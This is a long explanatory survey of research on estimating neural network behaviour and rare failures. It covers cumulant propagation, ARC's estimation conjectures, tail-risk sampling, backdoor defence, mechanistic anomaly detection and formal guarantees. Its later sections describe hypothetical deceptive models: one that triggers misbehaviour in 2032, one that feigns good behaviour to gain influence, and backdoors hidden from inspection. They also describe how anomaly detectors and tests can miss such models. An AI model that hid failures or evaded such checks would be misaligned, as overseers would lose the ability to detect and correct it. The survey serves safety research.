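The user first picks K, the highest cumulant order to track. The calculation starts from the inputs, whose variances are 1 and whose other cumulants are all 0, and then alternates between two steps.

The matrix step is exact. Suppose x and y are two uncorrelated inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, unit A receives 0.6x + 0.8y, and unit B receives x. Both totals have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. For a whole layer, the program multiplies the list of means by the weight matrix once, the table of covariances twice, and a table of order K cumulants K times.

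The activation step is usually approximate. If a unit's total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its output after ReLU has a mean of σ/√(2π), or 0.399σ, and a variance of 0.341σ². To get covariances, the program expands the activation function into polynomials suited to the bell curve, called Hermite polynomials. For two ReLU units with σ = 1 and correlation ρ, this gives

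covariance = ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

For A and B, with ρ = 0.6, the first two terms sum to 0.179, and the exact value is 0.180. A unit in the next layer that computes ReLU(A) minus half of ReLU(B) has a mean of 0.20 and a variance of 0.25. This weighted sum is no longer exactly Gaussian, so the estimate at the next activation step is less accurate unless the program also tracks third-order cumulants.

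The first few terms of the series give an accurate covariance for two different units of a wide random network. The units' correlation ρ is typically around 1/√n at width n, or 0.06 at a width of 256, where the first term alone is only about 2% too low. But a variance is the covariance of a unit with itself, so ρ is 1, and the first term gives 0.25 instead of 0.341 at any width. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues therefore calculate terms with repeated units separately. When K is odd, they also track a single total from the next order up, such as the sum of all variances when K is 1. When they left out both corrections, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

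### What the theorem guarantees

Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs gives a squared error of about ε². Each run takes on the order of n² operations, so the total is n²/ε². The main theorem gives a version of cumulant propagation that needs only n/ε². For a squared error of 1/n² and a width of 1,000, that means a billion operations instead of a trillion, before constant factors that get worse with depth. In symbols, if G(θ, ε) is the estimate for a network M with weights θ, then

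E over θ of ( G(θ, ε) − E over x of M(x) )² = O(ε²).

The proof by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues requires the number of layers to stay fixed while the width grows. It also requires polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although they believe they could extend the proof with more work. The target ε² must be at most of order 1/n². For coarser targets, they proved only that the method performs as well as sampling.

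This is an average-case guarantee over random weights. If the average squared error is ε², at most 1% of networks can have a squared error above 100ε², so the guarantee also limits the likely error on a single randomly drawn network. It doesn't cover trained networks. The earlier rule for a changed distribution, which lets failures grow by at most a factor of c, doesn't extend it to them, because training produces weights that would almost never be drawn at random. Sampling's guarantee holds for any weights, including trained ones.

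A theorem can also put its condition on the weights. In *A Concentration Result for Multilayer Feedforward Neural Networks*, Koponen (2026) considers ever larger networks in which the weights leading into each unit of a layer follow nearly the same fixed curve. If the inputs are independent and follow the same distribution, the output almost always lies close to one number, which depends only on the curves, the activation functions and the input distribution. Anyone can check the condition on a given network by sorting its weights. However, the theorem does not give the error for a network of a particular size, and it covers only networks whose output on random noise is nearly constant. There is no reason to expect trained networks to meet the condition, because useful units usually respond to different things.

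### Experiments at width 256

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover. They measured each network's true average with about 17 billion random runs and compared errors at equal numbers of arithmetic operations.

At width 256 with two hidden layers, the method's best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error. With four hidden layers, the advantage was 10-fold to 100-fold. With eight, the method did worse than sampling at the highest order tested, K = 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard improvement that spreads samples more evenly, made sampling at most about ten times better.

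As the theory predicts, the error also fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grew. In narrow networks, though, a higher order K sometimes made the estimate worse. For a network with L hidden layers, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ. If so, doubling the depth requires doubling the width to keep the same bound on the error.

These comparisons count operations, not seconds. In the current program, minor operations that hardly affect the count take up most of the running time.

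### A contest on deeper networks

ARC organised a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to find methods that work better on deep networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allowed any method, including sampling, but predicted that the best ones would not use sampling at all. AIcrowd limited each entry to a fixed number of operations per network and scored it mainly on squared error.

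The prediction failed in the first phase, which ended in July 2026 and used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. One entrant reported in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that they spent most of their effort on estimating from the weights before concluding that this was the wrong approach. Their final program, an improved sampler, had less than half the error of the contest's sampling reference at equal compute.

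*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, suggests why depth is so damaging. Errors in the estimated means neither grow nor fade from one layer to the next, so they accumulate over all 32 layers. Programs that tracked only means and covariances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. The gain from ARC's third-order version fell from 46-fold with four layers to 1.3-fold with 32, and the fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. The survey may well miss the best ideas, since the entrants at the top of the leaderboard had published nothing.

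Several entrants combined random sampling with estimates from the weights. If a sample gives a middle layer a higher average than the estimate from the weights does, the sample is probably unrepresentative in a way that also affects the output, and the program can correct the output for this. One team reduced its squared error by a factor of 2.4 this way. However, any error in the estimated mean carries over into the corrected output.

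For the second phase, which closed in October, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. One entry, described in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combined two estimates, giving three quarters of the weight to one from propagated covariances and one quarter to one from sampling. The combination did better than either estimate alone because their errors were different.

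### The matching sampling principle

ARC suspects that estimates from the weights can match sampling for a much broader class of models than random MLPs. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle and develops it in stages in *Competing with sampling* (2025).

In the first version, every network design has an estimator, which is a program that receives the weights, a tolerance ε and an explanation of the network. For every setting of the weights, there must be an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the number of weights, such that the estimator

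1. takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network,
2. has a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random runs achieve on average, and
3. is "mechanistic", meaning that it reasons from the network's structure.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, gives the working rule that an estimator should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network has ten yes-or-no inputs, giving 1,024 possible cases, and our initial guess for its average output is 0. If we run it on 100 cases and get 1 every time, sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator counts only the cases it has checked and returns 100/1,024, or about 0.1. It can return a higher estimate only if it has an explanation of why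 the network outputs 1. It may still choose at random which cases to check.

ARC argues that such a cautious program could keep up with sampling, though this isn't obvious. Its example is a circuit with 100 input bits that we would expect to output 1 half the time but that does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 random runs are enough to detect the difference. With so many possible inputs, a gap of that size can't be an accident, so something in the circuit must cause it. Perhaps several gates share inputs, in which case the explanation can include that fact. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation then only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations. If there is time for only 512, it runs those and assumes one half for the rest, which is still slightly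 better than sampling.

The first version has a loophole, because an explanation could state the answer. A network's average output is a single number, which fits within the permitted length, and the estimator would only have to copy it. Such an explanation would meet the time and accuracy requirements without describing any structure.

To close the loophole, ARC splits the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. The explanation has to be fixed in advance. A random draw then picks c, and the estimator must give the average output over x for that context. With a context of 100 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, far too many for an explanation to list the answers. The accuracy requirement becomes

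An estimate of the mean of M(c, x) over x is accurate on average over c if its mean squared error is at most ε² times the average variance of M(c, x) over x: E_c[(estimate − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

An explanation that captures how the network works should help with most of these questions. The estimator again has to be accurate only on average, this time over contexts, so it may be badly wrong about a few of them.

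The theorem on random MLPs fits this pattern if we treat the random weights as the context and leave the explanation empty. ARC also has an algorithm that estimates the probability that a random direction lies on the correct side of each of k random planes, and has extended it to estimate the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logic formula. ARC has since developed these results into fairly general methods for estimating averages of random products.

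An explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so ARC adds a "train and explain" version, in which one program trains the network while another writes the explanation. The second program sees the same random choices as the first and may take only a fixed multiple of the training time. The accuracy requirement then also averages over training runs. ARC also wants to watch the training because the weights might be scrambled in a way that defeats any analysis of the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its input-output behaviour.

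The estimator can accept the explanation without checking that it is true. For example, if training tried many candidate networks and kept an unusually lucky one, the explanation may include that fact without proof. This is a large concession, because a mistaken explanation can make the estimate wrong, and only the average over training runs offers any protection. In the proofs of Gross and colleagues, a mistaken explanation weakens the bound but can't make it false. ARC considered requiring explanations that the estimator can verify, but this would multiply the permitted running time by the number of weights.

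### Does a short explanation always exist?

The argument about the 100-bit circuit relied on the assumption that a very unlikely result must have a cause that someone could write down. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle and has turned one case of it into a precise claim, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) restates the conjecture and adapts it to neural networks.

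The original conjecture concerns random reversible circuits, which permute the strings of 3n bits. The relevant property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

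According to the conjecture, a single fast checker accepts at least one short explanation for every circuit with this property, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. Unlike a proof checker, it may therefore accept a false claim for up to 1% of random circuits. Without that allowance, the conjecture would require every circuit with the property to have a short proof that no input of a certain kind exists, which seems unlikely unless NP equals co-NP. If the conjecture is false even with this allowance, some circuits behave in extremely unlikely ways for no reason that a fast checker could recognise, and the same may be true of neural networks.

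Dunbar and Aaronson wanted a version about networks, which required random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, as they are for random circuits. They found that the activation function must average zero over a bell curve for this to hold. ReLU's average is 0.399. If two inputs have a correlation of 0, the correlation between the network's responses to them, over the random choice of weights, is 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1. If 0.399 is subtracted from ReLU, the correlation falls instead, from 0.6 to 0.53 after one layer, 0.45 after two and 0.38 after three. The S-shaped function tanh already averages zero.

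Their conjecture therefore uses wide tanh networks with n inputs, each 1 or −1, and n outputs. The supposedly rare property is that no input makes all the outputs negative. But as stated, this property doesn't look rare. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we should expect one such input per network on average. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of networks would have none, far more than the 1% the conjecture allows. Requiring only half of the outputs to be negative would make the property extremely rare.

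The comparison with circuits is also inexact, because the outputs of random circuits have exponentially small dependence, while Dunbar and Aaronson establish only polynomially small dependence for networks. Closing this gap may require exponentially wide networks. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. The argument for studying networks rather than circuits is that networks are closer to the systems people want to understand.

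### Trained networks

Training can produce the kind of connection that cumulant propagation leaves out. In the coin-flip example, all the information was in the third order, and with more coins it can be in an order too high to track. A random wide network is very unlikely to contain a strong connection of this kind, but training will create one if doing so reduces the loss.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 by minimizing their estimate of the difference between the two, instead of a difference measured on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates became less accurate as the weights moved away from their random starting point. One remedy they suggest is to treat trained weights as a random part plus a structured part that training selected to lower the loss, but they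 leave the details to future work.

ARC's first serious attempt to handle trained weights was for networks with one very wide hidden layer. Training sets only the weights out of that layer, and the weights into it stay random. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work here, so it rewrites the output unit's total input as a polynomial in the network's inputs. The explanation lists the polynomial's coefficients, which a second program could collect during training. The estimator then uses the coefficients to express the cumulants as an infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC reported partial progress in 2025.

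ARC's *AlgZoo* instead studies extremely small, fully trained networks. The ones it discusses in detail take in a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Best estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | much better than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that matches sampling |

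The network with ten weights divides the plane of inputs into six wedges and applies a different linear rule in each. In four of them, comparing two coefficients shows that the network is always right. In the other two, it compares a multiple of one number with a multiple of the other, and the multipliers agree to about one part in 2,048, so it can be wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal. Those inputs make up 1/(2π × 2,048) of the total, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the error rate that closely. By surprise accounting, the analysis takes about 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible match for the amount of optimisation that went into the network.

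Checking the wedges one by one doesn't scale, because their number can grow exponentially with the length of the list. For the network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

In the network with 432 weights, ARC looked for units with a recognisable job. Some keep track of the largest number so far, using the fact that ReLU(a − b) equals the larger of a and b, minus b. Others do the same while leaving out one position. ARC could explain 5 of the 16 units this way, and used the idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the remaining units have dense connections, and the small errors in the descriptions add up. This partial understanding did not produce an estimate as good as sampling. ARC has set producing one as an open challenge and would consider it a major breakthrough.

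An estimate is judged by a different standard from a guaranteed bound, which is why 432 weights are too many even though Gross and colleagues proved bounds for models with 8,320. Their cubic proof falls 4.6 percentage points short of the true accuracy, which is acceptable for a guaranteed bound but, as an estimate, is worse than testing the network on one random input. A network that is right 99.92% of the time almost always passes one test, and taking that result as its accuracy gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of only 2.8 points.

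ARC still plans to start from methods for random networks and adapt them with each step of training. According to the personal account of its research, there is not yet one non-trivial case in which ARC fully understands how to find such structure and use it in an estimate, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

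## Can weaker guarantees cover rare or deliberately caused failures?

Suppose a language model gives a disastrous answer to one question in a billion. Its average performance is nearly perfect, and random testing is very unlikely to reveal the problem. Even after 69,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of more than 40,000 failures per billion questions. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even rare behaviour will occur when people query a model billions of times a day.

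A failure can also be rare on ordinary inputs but easy to trigger for someone who looks for it. An attacker may try thousands of strange questions until one works. The model may also behave differently once testing is over. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A test on this year's questions would correctly find no failures this year, but it would miss the change in 2032.

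A very low failure probability protects against dangerous inputs becoming more common, as long as the stated distribution gives those inputs some chance of occurring. For example, if people become a billion times more likely to ask the dangerous questions, a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁵ rises to at most one in a million. If the failure probability is low enough, an average-case guarantee becomes a worst-case guarantee. The Max-of-4 model has 16.8 million equally likely inputs, so a failure rate below 1 in 16.8 million would mean that it never fails.

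### Weighting the dangerous cases

When Filan objected that overall accuracy is the wrong measure for someone worried about rare disasters, Gross replied that the proofs can easily use a different one, because they already bound each group of inputs separately. To make some failures count for more, we only have to change the weights:

average cost ≤ Σ (share of inputs in group) × (cost of a failure there) × (1 − proved accuracy there).

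If every failure carries a penalty of 1, the cubic proof for the Max-of-4 model bounds the average penalty at 0.047. Now suppose the penalty is 1,000 when all four numbers are below 7, where the model copies unreliably. These sequences are only 0.014% of the total, so leaving them out of the proof barely lowers its bound on average accuracy. But with the new penalty, leaving them out raises the bound on the average penalty from 0.047 to about 0.19.

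Gross warned of this loss. The same groups can also give an upper bound on the number of inputs that fail, but here the cubic proof can only show that at most about 790,000 fail, while the model actually fails on about 13,000.

Running the model on all 2,401 sequences in the dangerous group could repair the bound. This takes a seven-thousandth of the work of brute force, but still several hundred times the work of the cubic proof. It also requires knowing which inputs are dangerous and how to list or describe them. That is easy when each input is four small numbers, but nobody can describe in advance all the questions that would lead a language model to do something disastrous.

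### Multiplying small probabilities

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a disaster without finding an input that causes one. In adversarial training, the usual alternative, people or programs search for bad inputs and then train the model to handle them correctly. This can't correct failures that the search never finds. ARC instead treats the search as a distribution of inputs and estimates the probability that it will succeed, which may be one in a trillion per attempt even if every attempt so far has failed.

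To see how one could estimate such a number, suppose that a detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and we understand the network well enough to know that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Observing a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ random runs. But ARC points out that we can estimate the probability of each of the three conditions separately, with about 3 million runs in total. This is a minimum, since a million runs produce one example of each condition on average and often none. With 100 million runs per condition, the typical error of the product would be about 17%, and the total number of runs would still be billions of times smaller than 10¹⁸.

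All of the saving comes from assuming that the conditions are independent. If the first two always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the estimate. ARC has a similar example with 20 conditions, each with probability 1/100, for an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰. If some internal state, active on one in a billion inputs, brought about all 20 at once, that estimate would be too low by a factor of 10³¹.

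A model that deliberately causes harm would work this way, because a single decision would set off every step needed to carry it out. ARC's argument relies on such a common cause. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a harmless model would almost never take one by accident, whereas a deceptive model might sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity to cause harm. An estimator wouldn't need to be precise to tell the two models apart, but it would have to account for the decision, a connection that the presumption of independence omits unless someone identifies it.

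### Sampling towards the failure

Sampling can also measure failure rates far below the usual limit if it concentrates on inputs that are close to failing. In 2019 Stefan Webb, Tom Rainforth and colleagues applied multilevel splitting, a method that does this, to image classifiers. The method needs a measure of how close an input is to causing a failure, such as a wrong answer's score minus the right answer's.

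We could start with 1,000 random inputs, keep the 500 with the highest scores, and replace the other 500 with copies of them. We then move the copies at random without letting their scores drop below the cutoff. Each round halves the probability of the region that remains, so after 30 rounds the method reaches events with a probability of 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. Under ideal conditions, the typical error is about 17%. If each copy takes 100 random steps per round, the procedure needs about 1.5 million runs, compared with more than 30 billion for ordinary sampling with the same error.

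The method works only if the score rises gradually as inputs get closer to causing a failure. If a model fails only when its input contains an exact password, inputs with a nearly correct password may score no higher than any others, in which case the method can't use the score to find the failure.

### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports the main experiment on language models. It used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions in which each token is drawn independently. The rare event was a particular token being the model's top choice for the next token. Wu and Hilton ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs to find the true probabilities, and picked target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was then limited to 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs.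 With that many runs, ordinary sampling would miss even the most likely of these tokens about half the time.

They compared two kinds of method. One, importance sampling, draws inputs from a changed distribution that favours inputs likely to produce the target token, and then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely as before, each success on it counts as 1/1,000.

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs and uses the resulting activations to estimate how likely the model is to produce the target token. The most elaborate version splits the last layer's activations into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It combines every first part with every remainder, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations. This treats the two parts as independent, although in each run both come from the same input.

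Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did best. This was a setback for ARC, where Wu and Hilton did the work, because activation extrapolation is closer to the kind of reasoning ARC hopes to develop. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, ARC acknowledges that it had not surpassed importance sampling in its experiments.

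The ranking depends partly on how the estimates are scored. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. For someone checking whether a disaster is possible, an overestimate causes unnecessary work, while a false zero may lead them to release a dangerous model.

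Parulekar and Liu also applied multilevel splitting to activations instead of inputs. Activations vary smoothly, so they are easier to move towards a target than text, which changes a whole word at a time. The resulting estimates were closer to the truth on average than those of activation extrapolation, but errors for individual tokens varied more. When Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates much more than overestimates, activation extrapolation did better. The new method can also find activations that no text would produce, and Parulekar and Liu describe it as "not a formal safety-certification method".

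None of these experiments involved a harmful behaviour, and a sequence of independently drawn tokens is very different from a real conversation. Angell and colleagues study a more realistic event, a harmful answer to a fixed question. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question may get a safe answer a million times and then a harmful one. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then use importance sampling to correct the estimated probability for the alteration. This takes far fewer runs than repeatedly asking the original model, but the estimate applies only to the questions someone thought to test.

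Searching for inputs also has a more basic limit. Wu and Hilton's counterexample uses SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function with a 256-bit output. Suppose a model misbehaves only when that output matches one particular pattern. No known search could find such an input, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of misbehavior as zero. If we instead treat the output bits as random, we can estimate it as 2⁻²⁵⁶ without finding an example. Activation extrapolation can't yet reason this way about a real model, but it doesn't depend on finding an example either.

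### Rare events in random networks

For random networks, estimating the probability of rare events from the weights already works much better than sampling. Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3.

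Estimating the probability from the weights took about as much compute as 5,695 random runs. With that many runs, ordinary sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The estimate from the weights had a typical relative error of under 30% even for probabilities 100 times lower, or about 2 in a million. Sampling would need more than 6 million runs to match that. The estimate from the weights outperformed every alternative tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

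The advantage grows as events get rarer because the calculation doesn't require the event to occur. It approximates the distribution and estimates the event's probability from the tail. This is reasonable for a wide random network. But if training or an attacker has added a special mechanism for one rare input, the main part of the distribution may show no sign of it.

Wu and colleagues hope eventually to train networks directly on such estimates. A one-in-a-billion disaster may never occur during ordinary training, in which case the network can't learn to avoid it. An estimate based on the weights could assign the disaster a probability, which training could then reduce. But the estimate would have to remain accurate throughout training. Otherwise, training might lower it by shifting the danger to cases the estimator misses.

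### Failures that somebody has hidden

A backdoor is a failure that someone deliberately hides in a model while training it, and the input that sets it off is called the trigger. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that neither ordinary testing nor any efficient inspection of the finished weights will reveal.

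The result of a random test remains valid for a network with a backdoor. If the trigger almost never occurs in the test distribution, average accuracy is high, but that guarantee offers no protection from someone who knows the trigger. The same is true of a proved lower bound on average accuracy. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting are less reliable, because they can estimate a probability as zero when it is positive. The guarantee for mechanistic estimates of random networks does not apply, because it is an average over random weights and the attacker has chosen the weights.

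Guarantees that hold for any weights still hold when someone has chosen the weights to cause a failure. These include worst-case proofs about a region of inputs, randomised smoothing and randomised checks of a proof's arithmetic. A proof that a network behaves correctly throughout a region cannot succeed if the region contains a trigger for the failure. But these guarantees can't reveal a trigger that is outside the region or that the theorem doesn't cover, and for a large network the proofs may be too weak to establish anything.

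ARC suggests detecting the trigger when somebody uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker chooses a normal function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and produces an altered function that behaves differently on the trigger but almost identically elsewhere. The defender then gets either the normal function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

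With unlimited computing power, the defender can win if the two functions differ on a small enough share of ordinary inputs. For a neural network, that share must be much smaller than one divided by roughly the number of weights. The defender trains several new networks to imitate the suspect one on random inputs and takes a majority vote of their answers. If the failure is rare enough, most of the new networks are trained without any examples of it, so the majority gives the normal answer where the suspect network fails, and the mismatch reveals the failure.

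With limited computing power, the defender can lose, again under cryptographic assumptions. Even the positive result requires the trigger to be random. If the attacker could choose it, the defender would in general do no better than guess. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that this requirement makes the game a poor model of an AI system that decides when to misbehave by careful reasoning. Newly trained copies of such a system might learn to do the same.

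### Watching the training

In the cryptographic constructions, a defender who knew the attacker's secret could easily recognise the altered function. ARC thinks the training history could play a similar role, since it might show how a hidden failure arose. The "train and explain" approach would use that history. ARC would accept an explanation that takes as much computation as training, which would double the total computation.

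So far ARC has tried this only on the network with one wide hidden layer, where it partly succeeded, and has not tried it against a deliberately hidden failure. Wu and colleagues also think that handling networks chosen by an adversary will probably require access to the selection process. Anyone who downloads a finished network from a developer they don't trust lacks that access, so they can't use this approach.

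### Flagging behaviour with an unusual cause

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks each input as it arrives. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces it with a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. On a trusted set of examples, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. On a new input, the model may predict the same picture because someone will tamper with the cameras. ARC hopes to explain the model's behaviour on the trusted set and flag any input to which that explanation does not apply.

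Building the detector wouldn't require knowing the trigger, or even the kind of failure, in advance. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a simpler version of the idea on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. The detectors learned what was normal from the easiest quarter of the questions, with only names from the first group. The test used the hardest quarter, with names that were not in the detectors' training data.

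Most of the detectors did not use explanations in ARC's sense. A typical one measured how far the model's activations were from their usual values. Others measured how much the model's answer depended on particular internal parts, but they generally did well or poorly on the same tasks as the simpler detectors.

Johnston and colleagues scored the detectors by how often they rated a random abnormal example as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The best averages, 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama, came from detectors that could also study unlabelled examples from the test set. Detectors without that advantage did somewhat worse. Results on arithmetic were often good, but on the other tasks all the averages for Llama were below 0.8 and many were close to 0.5. No detector worked on every task for both models.

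Even 0.94 is far too low for detecting rare disasters. If the suspicion scores of normal and abnormal examples follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 86% of the abnormal examples also flags 14% of the normal ones. At a billion questions a day, that would mean about 140 million false alarms daily. Johnston and colleagues think the methods might be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use would probably require better detectors and tests. The faulty rules in their experiment were also simple, and nobody had tried to hide them.

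A better detector would still need a definition of "unusual". If a burglar attacks the vault with a tool that appears in none of the trusted examples, the normal explanation may fail even though the diamond is safe. The opposite problem arises with a deceptive model that has always behaved well in order to gain influence. When it stops behaving well, it is still acting for its usual reason, so the detector may not flag the change.

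## Do safety arguments for large models need proofs?

No large language model comes with a proof that it is safe. Researchers disagree about whether such proofs are possible and how useful they would be.

### Can proofs scale?

ARC considers provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal" because a proof needs a worst-case bound on every incidental interaction between the network's parts.

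Gross told Filan in 2025 that he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up. He is optimistic because networks generalise. A network can handle inputs that weren't in its training data only if it processes them like inputs that were, so it should have far fewer ways of processing inputs than there are possible inputs. For example, a language model probably processes synonyms in much the same way, so a proof could cover them as a single case.

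This is a good reason to expect short explanations, but a weaker reason to expect short proofs, because the model will treat two synonyms only approximately alike and the proof has to bound the difference. In the Max-of-4 model, the most compressed proofs lose more than half of the accuracy to structureless errors.

ARC's argument also has a gap, because it relies on examples from other fields where a lack of structure is hard to prove, such as the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add 1 when it's odd, you eventually reach 1. Some natural generalisations are undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. Like the digits of π, these examples make it plausible that networks lack short proofs, but they don't establish it.

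ARC and Gross also disagree less than it seems, because they are considering different networks. ARC is concerned with networks as ordinary training leaves them, while Gross wants to change them first, by training away useless noise and replacing lucky arrangements with systematic ones. His expectations are close to ARC's when the developer can't change the network. The open question for developers who can is how much capability the network would lose, which nobody has measured on a large model.

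Gross also finds failed proofs useful. He told Filan that the crosscoder bounds would almost certainly be vacuous, so the researchers planned to set aside the part of the calculation that carries errors through the network. They would use the rest to find which interactions between features would add the most error, since the explanation needs more work there.

### What counts as a guarantee

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that AI systems in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They don't think testing can show that a system meets them. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

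They propose a guarantee with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. They rank verifiers by the strength of the guarantee:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
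| 1–3 | Tests, which may be ad hoc, standardised or randomly generated from templates |
| 4–5 | An automated search for failures, using only outputs (4) or internal states as well (5) |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 8 | A search that also shows how much it has covered after a finite time |
| 9 | A certain upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

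Dalrymple and colleagues count only Levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. A proof that a system never fails and a proof that it fails at most once in a million cases are both at Level 9. Relaxing a guarantee from all inputs to most inputs therefore does not lower a proof's level, provided the bound is certain.

By this standard, the cubic proof for the Max-of-4 model belongs at Level 9, since it proves that the model fails on at most about 4.7% of uniformly drawn sequences. The certified boxes of Boetius and colleagues also belong there. Random testing is harder to place, because an unlucky sample can make its bound on the failure rate wrong, and Level 9 doesn't allow for that.

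A heuristic estimate is further from meeting the definition of a guaranteed safe system because nobody can state its chance of being wrong. The definition does allow estimates that converge to a valid bound as computation increases. But for estimates computed from a network's weights, Wu and colleagues have proved convergence only on average over random networks.

The difference between Levels 9 and 10 matters less than it might appear. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people don't have to read a formal proof to trust it, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it. A proof about a large model could therefore be far too long for a person to read and still be practical. It is useless only if a computer can't finish checking it or the bound is vacuous.

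The verifier can also ignore the network and check its outputs. One proposed example is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. If the verifier proves that each Rust program does the same as the C original, the proof doesn't have to account for the network's unexplained weights. This is probably the most practical way to avoid overly long proofs, but it works only when someone can state precisely what property the output must have, which would be hard for a chatbot's advice about a divorce.

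In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, discusses a related proposal to use AI to write verified software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports the idea but doubts that such software can match machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Some tasks would still need a network, and Hatfield-Dodds thinks even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle.

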